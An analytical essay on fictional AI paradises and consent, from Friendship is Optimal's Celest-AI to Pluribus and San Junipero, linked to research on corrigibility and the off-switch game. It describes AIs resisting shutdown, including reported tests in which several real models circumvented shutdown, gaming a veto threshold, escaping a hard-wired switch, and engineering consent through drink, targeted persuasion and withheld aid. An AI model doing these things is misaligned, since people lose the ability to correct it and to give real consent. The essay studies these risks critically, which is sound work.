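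The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar ideal, preference utilitarianism, in an essay on being "nicer than Clippy", an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. Preference utilitarianism is the view that people should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences. Carlsmith thinks it fails as a complete ethics, partly because of sadists and partly because of people who don't exist yet but could. Celest-AI faces both problems at once when it creates a sadist's victims.

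Carlsmith would generally let people do as they like with what is theirs, but he would not let them abuse a child at home or a digital mind on a personal computer. Residents of Equestria have something like a private home, called a shard, a version of the world that Celest-AI builds around one person or a group. Celest-AI's objective sets no such limit on what residents do there.

The words "through friendship and ponies" are arbitrary, but Celest-AI must follow them as strictly as the rest of its goal, so people can get what they value only as ponies living among ponies. Celest-AI compromises where it can. For example, it keeps ponies vegetarian but grows plants that taste of meat. Where people's minds don't suit life as a pony, it edits their minds, so new arrivals find ponies physically attractive.

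An arbitrary phrase in Celest-AI's objective can lead it to change someone's preferences. Suppose, for illustration, that the best human life would satisfy a man's values to 100 points, and the best life as a pony to only 70. Hanna's wording of the objective rules out the human life, which leaves him 30 points short. Celest-AI can make up most of that shortfall only by changing him. If it alters him to enjoy having hooves, his life as a pony rises to 95.

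Hanna also had to define "human", since only humans' values count. Her definition seems to depend on the structure of the brain. In a distant galaxy, Celest-AI finds a six-limbed species that fits the definition, and it persuades them to upload as well. Other intelligent species don't fit, so it takes them apart for raw material. It doesn't ask them first, because the consent rule protects only humans. Celest-AI has nothing against these species, whereas Prime Intellect switched off the aliens because they might become dangerous.

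Celest-AI's objective has no end point. More matter makes a bigger computer, which can run more ponies, larger worlds and longer lives. Soon after the last human on Earth dies, Celest-AI begins converting the planet and every plant and animal left on it into computer hardware. It then moves on to the rest of the Milky Way and sends copies of itself to other galaxies. It can't travel faster than light, but it is immortal and willing to wait.

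The aliens would have died even if the AI's goal had been something more dignified than "friendship and ponies". Carlsmith argues that an AI trying to fill the universe with its favourite pattern has a reason to destroy whatever is already there, even if the pattern is pure pleasure. He separates the fear that such an AI will kill people and take what belongs to them from the fear that its tastes will decide what becomes of everything else. A tolerant person might accept galaxies of ponies if nobody had lived there before. To spare the aliens, the AI needed what Carlsmith calls niceness, which includes treating someone's wish not to die as a reason not to kill them.

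### How the consent rule becomes a target

Celest-AI uploads only people who have agreed aloud or in writing, whereas the humanoids took Underhill's business even though he refused to sign their form. But Hanna's rule lets Celest-AI engineer that agreement, and it has an enormous incentive to do so.

Suppose a year of perfectly satisfied values is worth 100 points. A man of seventy who stays outside may have ten years left, worth at most 1,000 points. If he uploads and lives for a million years, Celest-AI can collect 100 million. Raising his chance of consenting by one in a thousand is then worth 100,000 points, a hundred times as much as the rest of his life outside. Equestria lasts for hundreds of millions of years in the novella, so the real difference would be even larger.

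The consent rule stops Celest-AI from uploading people by force. It also makes a person's agreement the most valuable thing they can give her, and she might use their comfort, friendships and health to get it.

Celest-AI first learns about people while they play. Readers commenting on Chatoyance's story noticed that the game pronounces the heroine's unusual name, Síofra, correctly the first time and later sends her to bed. One comment, evidently by Iceman, accepts the criticism that Celest-AI talks to everyone in much the same way in *Friendship is Optimal*, even though it would obviously adapt to each listener.

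The AI then chooses an argument that suits the person. David has had no luck with dating, so it tells him that most of the attractive women at college chase a minority of "bad boys" and that people have always lied to him about this. The novella doesn't establish whether the claim is true, but it persuades David. The AI also uses points and badges to persuade people who like to see numbers rise.

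Refusing also becomes less attractive as more people leave. Many of those who go had essential but unsatisfying jobs, so life gets harder for everyone who stays. A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows how such departures can spread. If one household on a street of ten will leave as soon as Celest-AI invites it, another once one neighbour has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on up to nine, then all ten will leave.

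Now suppose that the household waiting for one departure decides to wait for two. Only one household leaves, and the other nine stay. If Celest-AI can persuade one more to go, the rest will follow as before, and it knows everyone on the street well enough to choose which household to approach. Each household has agreed to its own move, but nobody has asked the residents whether they want the whole street to empty.

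Celest-AI also keeps asking people who refuse, and an agreement is permanent. According to the fans' page, any agreement counts, even one shouted in anger. If a tired person has a 1 per cent chance of agreeing on any given day, the chance that they will have agreed reaches half after 69 days and 97 per cent after a year.

The same page says that Celest-AI lets a man die rather than give him medical aid. Asimov's inaction clause would require a robot to treat him. Celest-AI's objective gives it little reason to do so, because a healthy man can withhold consent for longer. Other people may also consent sooner if they learn that those who refuse get no medical aid.

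TV Tropes' *YMMV / Friendship is Optimal*, which collects readers' opinions, says that Celest-AI could arrange events so that almost anyone, however reluctant, would agree to upload. But the last man on Earth dies without uploading. TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal: Always Say No* describes a spin-off by Defoloce about Greg, a former American soldier who helps willing people upload after most of the population has gone. He keeps refusing to upload, but Celest-AI loses little by this while he is helping others do it.

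### Lars agrees twice

Lars, who handles business at Hofvarpnir, thinks ponies are too girly. He objects to the deal that Celest-AI negotiates for uploading the public, but goes along with it because there is money in it and he can claim the idea as his own. Then so many people upload that he has less and less to spend the money on. At one of the Equestria Experience centres, where people can upload, an enraged restaurant owner smashes a pony statue with a frying pan and threatens Lars with the pan.

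Celest-AI will only talk to Lars if he comes to a centre. When he objects that arranging events until people upload amounts to coercing them, it replies that this isn't coercion under the definition in its program. He gets drunk on a single virtual beer, and TV Tropes says the story suggests that Celest-AI put a large amount of alcohol into his bloodstream. He agrees to upload while drunk.

His first month as a pony called Hoppy Times is miserable. He then learns that Celest-AI could have changed his brain to make him enjoy being a pony, but that he would have refused if offered this at the start. He asks why it didn't arrange for him to decide for himself that he wanted the change. It stares at him until he realises that it has done so. Celest-AI alters him at his request, and he then spends most of his time drinking and having sex.

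Few courts would accept his drunken agreement to upload. His request for the change is much better evidence of consent, because he is sober, knows from experience what he wants to escape, and even knows that Celest-AI manipulated him. Ruth made no such request before the humanoids gave her euphoride.

But Lars can't go home, because uploading destroyed his body. He can only choose between being an unhappy pony and a happy one. Someone tricked into boarding a ship may sensibly ask for seasickness pills in the middle of the ocean. The crew should give her the pills, but her request doesn't make the trick acceptable.

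The rule that people must ask before Celest-AI changes them also helped cause his suffering. If he had been comfortable, he would have had no reason to ask. A month of misery was little compared with a million years of greater satisfaction, so the rule meant to protect his mind gave Celest-AI a reason to make him unhappy first.

### What real consent would require

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) distinguishes two meanings of consent. It can mean that people deliberately authorise something, understanding what it is and free from anyone's control, or that they have met an institution's requirements, for example by signing a hospital form. Hospitals use the signature as evidence of a real decision, which works tolerably well when staff have little to gain from a confused patient's signature. Celest-AI has a great deal to gain from confused consent,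 and Hanna's rule requires only the equivalent of a signature.

Several conditions of a real decision are missing:

| Condition | How the story falls short |
|---|---|
| Information | Lars doesn't know about the extra alcohol or the month that awaits him |
| Competence | Lars is drunk, and another person who uploads is a young girl |
| Freedom from manipulation | Celest-AI exploits David's loneliness |
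| The option to refuse | It asks again after every refusal while life outside gets worse |
| The option to go back | The process destroys the person's body |

The girl, Rachel, runs away from an abusive mother and becomes a pegasus. An age limit would have kept her out of Equestria, but it might have sent her back to her mother. The best rule for her would let another adult protect her without requiring her to leave the human world forever.

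Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill. Their only alternative is death, but this alone doesn't make their consent worthless, since doctors routinely accept dying patients' consent to risky surgery. Celest-AI did not cause their illness. A bad alternative undermines consent more when the persuader created it, or keeps it bad to get agreement.

### Stricter rules against a better persuader

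Eldraeverse's *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a post on a science fiction writer's blog, treats the novella as a perfect example of getting only the tiniest thing wrong when making a godlike AI. It calls the humans absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who might try to make one. The benevolent AI in the blog's own fictional universe would gladly satisfy people through friendship and ponies, but with "rather tighter consent rules" and ethical constraints.

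Tighter rules would help against careless agreements, but much less against agreements that Celest-AI had engineered. Suppose that people had to agree on three separate days, sober each time. Someone with a 1 per cent chance of agreeing carelessly on any one day would have only a one in a million chance of doing so on all three. Beer would no longer be enough to get Lars's agreement. But if Celest-AI had already arranged his life so that he was 90 per cent likely to agree on each occasion, the chance that he would agree all three times would still be 73 per cent.

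Requiring more information has a similar problem. If there are ten true facts in favour of uploading and ten against, a speaker who chooses five can make a one-sided case without lying. Hanna could require all twenty, but Celest-AI would still choose the order, the examples and when to present them. Knowing that someone is a manipulator isn't always enough protection either, as Lars found. *Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit* (Skyros, 2015) follows a man who worries from the start about what Hofvarpnir is building and soon ends up in a situation he can't handle anyway.

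A ban on manipulation would address the problem more directly, but someone would have to define manipulation. Hanna already had a definition of coercion, and Celest-AI worked around it. A ban on influencing people's decisions would stop it from doing almost anything, because it can predict how a kind word, a new game or a silence will affect them. If the ban covered only particular tricks, Celest-AI would be free to find others.

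Hanna could instead have removed the reward for persuading. If a refusal scored exactly as many points as an upload, Celest-AI would have no reason to get Lars drunk. But if a refusal scored even slightly more, Celest-AI would start talking dying patients out of a rescue they wanted. It would also need a separate reason to look after the people who stayed behind, since their refusal would already have earned it the maximum score.

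Guaranteeing that people who refuse can still live well would probably change more lives than any other protection. Celest-AI has enough resources to run hospitals and farms for them, and a rule could limit it to one invitation every few years. The families remaining on the street of ten households would then have less reason to follow their neighbours. They would still miss them, and Lars would probably have complained that machines ran all the restaurants.

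Being able to return would also lower the standard that consent has to meet. In a story in the magazine Strange Horizons, an AI called Allocator offers a man named Charlie a tour of simulated realities. It promises that he will be in no danger and may return at any time, then asks, "Do you consent?" Charlie answers, "I suppose so." That answer is good enough for a visit, but it would be a poor basis for leaving one's body forever. If Lars could have gone home after an hour, the trick with the beer would still have been nasty, but its consequences would have been limited.

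Celest-AI lets some people die if they ask and it is convinced that death would satisfy their values, so the AI they want to leave decides whether they can. Very few people in Equestria tire of immortality over hundreds of millions of years, but Celest-AI can remove people's boredom if they consent. The small number who want to leave is therefore weak evidence that unaltered people would be happy to stay.

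### The only witness in Caelum Est Conterrens

Síofra, the heroine of Chatoyance's sequel, has nobody to ask about her consent except the AI that obtained it. She is 46, lives in Berlin and hates her job. By the tenth chapter, she is at an Equestria Experience centre, about to become a pony called Lavender Rhapsody.

Over ten hours, tiny machines replace Síofra's brain with a metallic copy. What remains of her body becomes garden compost. Celest-AI discards the part of the recorded pattern that is common to all humans, which is most of it, and runs the rest on its own improved version of a human mind. It also repairs her injuries. She lost half her sense of smell as a child when she rode her bicycle down a flight of stairs, and when she wakes up she can smell flowers properly again.

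She wakes up happy, and lunch is one of the most intense experiences of her life. But at bedtime, she realises she can't remember agreeing. Her last clear memory is of walking past the plastic pony outside the centre, and after that she has only a faint impression of having no money. She asks what she was thinking and whether she said anything.

Celest-AI says that it wasn't yet connected to her mind and that people seldom remember the last few minutes. It tells her that she took some deep breaths, seemed frightened and stated her wish in a clear, firm voice. It adds that she was very brave.

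This may all be true, since memories take time to form and nothing in the chapter shows that Celest-AI is lying. But it would have a reason to give the same account even if she had cried, hesitated or shouted the words in anger. People sign wills in front of witnesses who don't inherit because an heir might also have a reason to misreport what happened. She could have answered her question with a recording kept by someone else, provided that Celest-AI couldn't alter the recording or her.

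Lavender also asks whether she is still herself. Celest-AI asks her name and gets her to say that she remembers her old life, then tells her that she has answered her own question. Lavender is satisfied and feels ashamed of making such a fuss. Her memories and her sense of being the same person are some evidence that she is, but she is judging them with a mind that Celest-AI has just rebuilt.

Some fans think that every uploaded person is dead and that Celest-AI probably alters the copies so they never question it too deeply. Other writers in the shared setting avoid the problem of death by moving neurons into the computer one at a time while the brain stays awake. If those fans are right, Síofra agreed to die without knowing it, and honest descriptions of Equestria's food and scenery would not have told her that uploading would kill her.

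### Consent to a needle in Pluribus

The television series *Pluribus* (2025), created by Vince Gilligan, has a similar problem with consent, but the power that wants people to agree is a collective human mind rather than an AI. Scientists reconstruct a virus from a signal from space, and it joins nearly everyone on Earth into a single contented mind without their consent. Hundreds of millions die. About a dozen people are immune, including the novelist Carol Sturka, who wants to reverse what has happened.

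The joined people won't deliberately kill anything, and they try to give Carol whatever she wants, even a live hand grenade. They also feel compelled to make her one of them. They need her stem cells to do this, but they won't put a needle into her body without her consent, which she refuses to give.

Earlier, the joined mind was reluctant to say whether the joining could be undone, so Carol secretly gave a truth drug to Zosia, the woman it had sent to look after her. Zosia nearly died. Everyone else then left the city, and Carol spent more than a month alone before she begged them to come back. Zosia returned, and the two became lovers. The joined mind may have left only because it needed to keep away from Carol, but loneliness weakened her resistance as much as a deliberate plan could have.

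Another immune woman, Kusimayu, agrees to join her family. They and the rest of her village have kept up their old life around her, with singing and animals. As soon as she joins, they stop singing and abandon the village, and her young goat runs after her. She wanted to belong with these people, but they kept up part of what made them familiar only while they waited for her answer.

At the end of the first season, Carol discovers that her refusal has not protected her. The joined people are making the stem cells they need from eggs she froze years earlier. They have kept their promise about the needle, much as Celest-AI keeps to its definition of coercion. Carol thought she was refusing to join them, but under their rule she had refused only the procedure.

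## Whether anyone can stop or repair the AI

The joined people in *Pluribus* have a reason not to help Carol undo the joining, because a cure would end their shared contentment. An AI with the wrong objective has a similar reason not to help its makers fix it, since the repair would stop it from pursuing that objective.

### Why a repair looks like damage

If Sledge had managed to rewrite the Prime Directive so that freedom counted equally, the humanoids would have split their ten units of effort evenly between safety and freedom, and people would have been better off. But the humanoids would judge his plan by their existing Directive, which counts only safety, and by that measure the world would fall from √10 (3.16) to √5 (2.24). They have the same reason to refuse as a doctor offered a pill that would make her care less about her patients.

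Switching them off would be worse still, because then nobody would guard anyone. An AI could reach this conclusion without a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses Stuart Russell's example of a robot with an errand: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite its usual incentives to resist. Such an AI would let people alter it or turn it off, and would not manipulate or deceive them. It would tend to repair its off switch if it broke, and would keep itself correctable as it developed.

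The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under six assumptions, an AI that expects to do better by its own standards if it keeps running will try to stop anyone from pressing its off switch. If it expects to do better switched off, it will press the switch itself. It will leave the switch alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects to the assumption that an AI doesn't care whether it has interfered with its shutdown button. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but would rather drop it once Thorstad tells him to. An AI that cared about people's wishes might stop for the same reason, but only if it cared about those wishes more than its other goals. The humanoids care about obeying, but they care more about guarding people from harm.

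Experiments with real models give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of it may therefore have been confusion about which instruction took priority, which plays no part in Williamson's story.

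### "Failed Utopia #4-2"

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), people can get rid of the AI by asking, and they do.

Stephen Grass wakes in a stone cell, younger and oddly light. A fingertip he lost years ago has grown back, and his wedding ring is missing. A weeping woman is in the cell with him, more beautiful than anyone he has ever met. A withered figure appears and explains the situation as a fairy tale in which a man who was "very nearly wise" found a young genie in a lamp, brought it up in secret and wished for people to be happy. The genie is the AI, and the man is its programmer.

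The programmer knew the old tales about wishes that go wrong. When the young AI asked about making people happy by drugging them, telling them pleasant lies or arranging their lives for them, he made it never want to lie, arrange people's lives or, above all, tamper with anyone's mind or personality. He wrote 107 precautions in all and thought he was being very careful. Then the AI reached full power in about three hours, sooner than he expected.

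The AI has since stopped Stephen from ageing, put guards in the air to prevent killing and adjusted his body to thrive on cake. It has also moved every man to Mars and every woman somewhere far away, apparently Venus. It explains that men and women can make each other somewhat happy but not as happy as possible, because what each wants is too far from what the other is. It could close the gap only by altering their minds, which it doesn't want to do.

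So the AI has left Stephen's mind alone and replaced his wife, Helen. The woman in the cell is a verthandi, a new kind of person whom the AI designed as his match and created five minutes earlier. The women have custom-made companions too, though the AI won't describe them.

Lawrence and Hanna also tried to protect people's minds, and in Yudkowsky's story that protection helps cause the disaster. The list didn't protect marriages, so the AI changed those instead of people's minds. It also took Stephen away from his daughter, Lisa. The AI's argument is entirely about couples and doesn't explain why fathers should be separated from daughters.

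Stephen protests that he doesn't want any of this. The AI answers that it can predict every argument he will make, and that it knows how people would have wanted it programmed if they had foreseen the consequences. "I know all this already, but I was not programmed to care," it says. Its programmer understood that people can be wrong about what will make them happy, so he didn't include their objections among the things that should stop it. The AI expects people to be considerably happier in about a week.

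Stephen asks it to die. It replies that about 89.8 per cent of humanity has already asked for this, and that one of the 107 precautions sets the critical threshold at 90 per cent. It then vanishes, the cell door opens, and Stephen staggers out onto Mars and vomits on the new grass.

### What the 90 per cent rule saves

The rule saves whatever the AI had not yet changed. Before it goes, the AI tells Stephen that if he ever rages against his fate, he should be glad it didn't last longer. People still have their own minds and are now free to build spaceships or a better AI, a chance the inhabitants of Cyberspace never had.

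But everything the AI has already done stays in place, and it was the only thing that could take billions of people home. Mars has no industry, and the AI expects Stephen to need decades before he can travel to Helen. It says she will not stay faithful to him that long.

The companions would make even a perfect repair difficult. The verthandi in the cell has feelings and tells Stephen that she would never have done this to anyone. If every man and woman has one companion, there are as many companions as humans, and restoring the old world would mean abandoning or destroying billions of innocent people. The companions also have no vote under the rule, which counts only the human species. If it counted companions too, a request from every human for the AI to die would amount to only half the vote.

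Ninety per cent is also a very high threshold. The world had about 6.8 billion people in 2009, so roughly 6.1 billion had to ask for the AI to be dead. If only 85 per cent had asked, it could have ignored 5.8 billion requests. Babies under two, about one person in 25, can't ask.

An AI that wanted to last could have aimed for 89 per cent, perhaps by keeping some of the men asleep for a few weeks while the others calmed down. Celest-AI turned Hanna's consent rule into a target in the same way. Yudkowsky doesn't explain why his AI didn't do this. Another precaution might have prevented it, or perhaps it had finished most of its work and knew that the results would outlast it, whereas an AI whose plan needed a century of supervision would have had much more to lose.

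An AI could also want to reach the threshold. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, which would remove the usual motive for resisting shutdown. One objection is that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, and making nearly everyone on Earth furious in one day would be an effective way to do that. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this objection.

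Lowering the threshold to 50 per cent would have ended the AI sooner, but Stephen would still have been on Mars. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites earlier work in which an AI should do more than obey a shutdown request. It should also keep people informed enough to make the request when it would help, and shutting it down should do no harm. Yudkowsky's AI does fairly well at making its shutdown harmless, since the guards in the air keep working without it, but it fails to keep people informed, because Stephen hears about the plan only after the AI has carried it out.

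### The value of a veto

An AI has a reason to consult people before it acts if it isn't sure what they want. In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, a robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off.

An AI might have a plan with an 80 per cent chance of being worth +10 to people and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −30. The AI can't tell which value is correct, but the person can.

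| What the AI does | If the plan is good (80%) | If the plan is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Asks first | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the AI's plan has an 80% chance of gaining 10 points and a 20% chance of losing 30. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 points on average. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, because the person vetoes the bad plans. The AI therefore gains 6 points by leaving its off switch working, and nobody has to force it to, since a veto prevents what is, by the AI's own measure, a mistake.

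An AI that is certain the plan is worth +10 expects 10 points whether it asks or not, as long as it trusts the person to approve a good plan. If it thinks the person might wrongly refuse one good plan in twenty, it expects only 9.5 from asking, so it prefers to go ahead without asking. The plan is still worth 2 on average, however certain the AI is.

Yudkowsky's AI is certain that its purpose is to make people happy and thinks it knows how, so it can't learn anything from Stephen's refusal.

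### People who judge badly

The figure of 8 holds only if the person never makes a mistake. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, asking is worth 8 − 14*e*. Each extra percentage point of error lowers that value by 0.14, of which 0.08 comes from refusing good plans and 0.06 from approving bad ones. At an error rate of 10 per cent, asking is worth 6.6. Its value falls to 2, the same as acting at once, when the person is wrong about 43 per cent of the time.

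So the AI should listen even to a rather poor judge, but only while it has serious doubts. If it becomes 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.6 and asking a perfect judge is worth 9.9, so it should stop asking anyone who is wrong more than about 3 per cent of the time. As the AI learns, fewer people will be worth consulting.

Sometimes that is the right result. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what they really want can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. The humanoids apply this reasoning to everyone, treating adults as if they were toddlers.

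Asking also makes sense only if the delay does little harm. The AI in the example should act at once if waiting would lose more than 6 points. Caroline's heart had stopped when Prime Intellect found her, so it could neither ask her nor wait.

### Doubts about the wrong things

An AI's doubt helps only if the possibilities it considers include the truth. A humanoid might be unsure how many people cut themselves with kitchen knives, but if it never considers that Aurora might value cooking for herself, it will assume she is complaining because she misjudges the danger of knives.

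In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes an example with a programming error. An AI can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. In one case in ten, a minus sign in the program has become a plus, so the AI believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. The AI is uncertain, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend, but it believes the risky option is better either way. It therefore chooses that option whatever the person advises, and ignores an order to shut down.

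The error and the bad outcome coincide in 5 per cent of games. Each time the loss is 50 points, for an average of 2.5 points per game. That is more than the 2 points a player can win at most, so people would do better not to play.

Carey then gives the AI a hard-wired switch that works regardless of what the AI believes. The person orders the safe option, then tells the AI to shut down. A sound AI scores 1 point and a faulty one scores 0, for an average of 0.9. That average is modest, but this approach avoids the possible loss of 50 points. Lawrence's circuit breakers worked as this kind of switch until Prime Intellect copied itself outside the building.

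Prime Intellect's escape illustrates the weakness of a hard-wired switch. If Carey's faulty AI can find a way around the place where the switch works, it will use it, and the game becomes a losing one again. Rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown has problems too. A large enough reward makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong, and if the reward exactly matches what it would lose, any tiny advantage in avoiding the switch can lead it to do so.

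### When the AI knows more than the judge

The AIs in these stories also know far more than the people who might veto their plans. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) found that knowing more than a person can lead an AI to act without giving that person a chance to veto, even when the person is perfectly rational and the AI shares their interests.

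In one example, a user wants an AI to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new system, and only the AI knows which system the deletion code works on. The four combinations of system and code are equally likely.

| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Computer with the old system | +3 | −5 |
| Computer with the new system | −1 | +5 |

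If the AI always asks, the user has to answer without knowing which code the AI has. The user's best policy is then to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which averages 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, because the user then knows that any question is about the new code.

The user benefits from an AI that sometimes doesn't ask, so bypassing a person isn't always a sign of bad intentions. But Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI that sees everything the person sees never needs to ask. Celest-AI, which examines people's whole minds, comes close to this. Not asking would do no harm if the AI's objective were right, but if Hanna has written the wrong objective, her AI stops asking when she most needs to be able to say no.

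### Altering the judge

After a dose of euphoride, Ruth would probably approve any plan the humanoids put to her. If she approves every plan, the value of asking her falls from 8 to 2, the same as if they hadn't asked.

An AI trying to learn Ruth's real opinion would keep the drug away from her, because drugging her would lose it 6 points' worth of information. But an AI that scores a plan by whether she approves of it afterwards would record +10 every time it drugged her. Its score would rise from 8 to 10 while the true value fell to 2.

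A ban on drugs and surgery would block the AI's most direct way to influence Ruth. The AI could still leave the −30 out of its description of the plan, or present the plan when she was tired. Garber and colleagues cite earlier work which found that an AI trying to help someone can have an incentive to tamper with what that person observes. So the ban would also have to cover tampering with Ruth's evidence.

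The makers could tell the AI to follow the wishes people had before it began to influence them. The AI would then gain nothing by changing what people want. But if someone came to love a new kind of life for good reasons of her own, the AI would still follow her old wishes, and children born after its influence began would have no earlier wishes for it to follow.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) attributes a more hopeful possibility to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. If training rewards an AI for deferring to people, it may come to want to stay correctable and help its makers fix their mistakes. *The Veto Variable* also notes that no result yet settles whether this would work, particularly in situations unlike the training.

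Most of the people who try to stop the machines in these stories act too late:

| Story | Who might have stopped the AI | Means | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" | Sledge | Rewriting the Prime Directive, then destroying the Central | The humanoids kept him from the relays and shielded the Central |
| *The Humanoids* | Forester and the psychic rebels | Changing the Directive on Wing IV | The attempt failed, and the humanoids altered Forester's mind |
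| "The Evitable Conflict" | The Society for Humanity | Disobeying the Machines' instructions | The Machines quietly reduced its members' influence |
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* | Lawrence | Circuit breakers, then the Debugger | He couldn't bring himself to use the first, and Prime Intellect locked him out of the second |
| *Friendship is Optimal* | Hanna | Not releasing Celest-AI | She feared that someone else would build a worse AI |
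| "Failed Utopia #4-2" | 90 per cent of humanity | Asking the AI to die | Nothing, but it had already divided humanity |

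## "San Junipero", a simulated paradise that people choose

The simulated town in "San Junipero" is run by a company called TCKR Systems, not an AI, and people sign up to live there. This report includes the episode as a comparison with the imposed paradises.

Yorkie, a shy woman in glasses, meets the confident Kelly in 1987 in a nightclub called Tucker's. A week later they spend the night together, and then Kelly disappears. Visitors can choose which period they go out in, so Yorkie looks for her in several years and finds her in 2002. Kelly admits that she is dying and had only wanted some fun. Outside the simulation, both women are old. At 21, Yorkie told her parents that she was gay, drove off upset when they took it badly, and crashed. She has been paralysed for the forty years since and can't speak.

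### How people get in and out

Living visitors get five hours a week, ending at midnight. Reactor's *Do You Know What That’s Worth?* (2016) describes this as a free trial. According to the *San Junipero* entry in Theme Ontology, a catalogue of story themes, access is rationed because people would otherwise ignore the real world. Kelly repeats the official warning about losing touch with one's body, but says this happens in every retirement home anyway.

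| | Living visitors | Permanent residents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Five hours a week | No limit |
| Senses | Dulled, so Kelly's cigarettes taste of nothing | Yorkie can smell the sea and feel the sand |
| Body outside | Alive, with a small device on the temple | Dead |
| Way out | Wait until midnight | Delete oneself |

The dulled senses make the town seem worse than it is, but the short visits probably make it seem better. When Kelly meets Yorkie, doctors have already told Kelly that she has only months to live. If she visited every week for six months, she would have spent 130 hours there, mostly on nights out. A resident awake for sixteen hours a day would spend that long there in just over eight days. Most seaside resorts would seem good after so short a stay, so her visits are weak evidence of what living there permanently would be like.

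Yorkie wants to die so that she can stay in San Junipero permanently. Her nurse, Greg, explains that the law requires agreement from the patient, a doctor and a family member, to stop people from ending their lives just because they prefer San Junipero. Yorkie's parents won't sign. Greg has offered to marry her so he can sign as her husband, but Kelly proposes instead, marries her and authorises her death.

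Requiring a relative's signature is a sensible safeguard in most families, because relatives know the patient and usually want her to live, but here it gives a veto to the parents who rejected Yorkie. Her marriage to Kelly gets around the veto. It also shows how weak the rule is, since Kelly has known Yorkie for only a few weeks, and a stranger who wanted an old woman's house could marry her and sign the same form.

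Yorkie's case is convincing because she had decided before she met Kelly. Nobody lied to her, got her drunk or waited for a bad day to get her consent, as Celest-AI did with its reluctant players. Her case meets the legal requirement of three signatures, and her own signature reflects a real decision.

Residents can leave too. When Kelly refuses to join her, Yorkie shouts "It's not a trap!", a line that Donald (2016) singles out in *Black Mirror is the perfect antidote to the 'Bury Your Gays' trope*. Yorkie adds that anyone can leave in an instant, though she has only just moved in and nobody leaves during the episode. Leaving also means ceasing to exist, because the resident's body is gone. Residents still have more freedom than the humanoids allowed Underhill, who couldn't even open a window.

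### Why Kelly says no

Kelly was married for 49 years. Her daughter died at 39, before San Junipero existed. When her husband, Richard, was dying, he turned down the chance to go there. Reactor explains that he hoped to be with their daughter in an afterlife. One of the site's readers found this odd, because if people have souls, a recording on a computer shouldn't keep Richard's soul out of heaven.

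The puzzle goes away if Richard refused out of loyalty. In Kelly's account, he asked how he could go when their daughter had missed out. In that case, TCKR could not have persuaded him by making the simulation more pleasant. Kelly doesn't believe in heaven and thinks that Richard and their daughter are nowhere. If she refused to be uploaded, she would give up a second youth without being reunited with them, but going without them feels to her like a betrayal.

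Yorkie sees only what Richard gave up and what Kelly lost through his choice, so she tells Kelly that he left her, and Kelly slaps her. An AI that measures satisfaction might make the same mistake.

Kelly's other reason is the Quagmire, a club on the edge of town. Cinemalogue's *The Blue Pill* (2016) says permanent residents go there to mosh, fight and try anything extreme in the hope of feeling something. Kelly calls them "lost fucks" and asks why anyone would want to spend forever in a place where nothing matters. In the real world, a car crash left Yorkie paralysed for forty years, but when Kelly deliberately crashes her truck after the argument, she goes through the windscreen and gets up without a scratch.

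The Quagmire is the episode's version of the argument from boredom. San Junipero can't be very old, since it opened after the daughter's death, yet some residents are already desperate. A reader commenting on an essay by the critic Caemeron Crain noticed this and compared the town to the Hotel California, which guests in the Eagles' song can never leave.

But the club is weak evidence about residents in general. Reactor noted that some of its customers are having fun and others look joyless. Some may also be visitors who leave by midnight. The unhappiest residents naturally gather in the place that offers the strongest sensations, so the club makes residents as a whole seem unhappier than they are. The number of residents who delete themselves each year would be better evidence, but only TCKR would have it.

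*The Supernatural Necropolis of San Junipero*, a journal article, reads the bars Tucker's and the Quagmire as heaven and hell. The allegory works, although people in the Quagmire can go back to Tucker's, an option the damned don't usually have.

### Why she changes her mind

Kelly later tells her carer that, all things considered, she is ready "for the rest of it". She dies by euthanasia and joins Yorkie. Reactor loved the episode but felt a step was missing, because Kelly had argued so well for the opposite decision. Frame Rated also asks whether viewers can believe in her choice and whether she can hedge her bets in this way.

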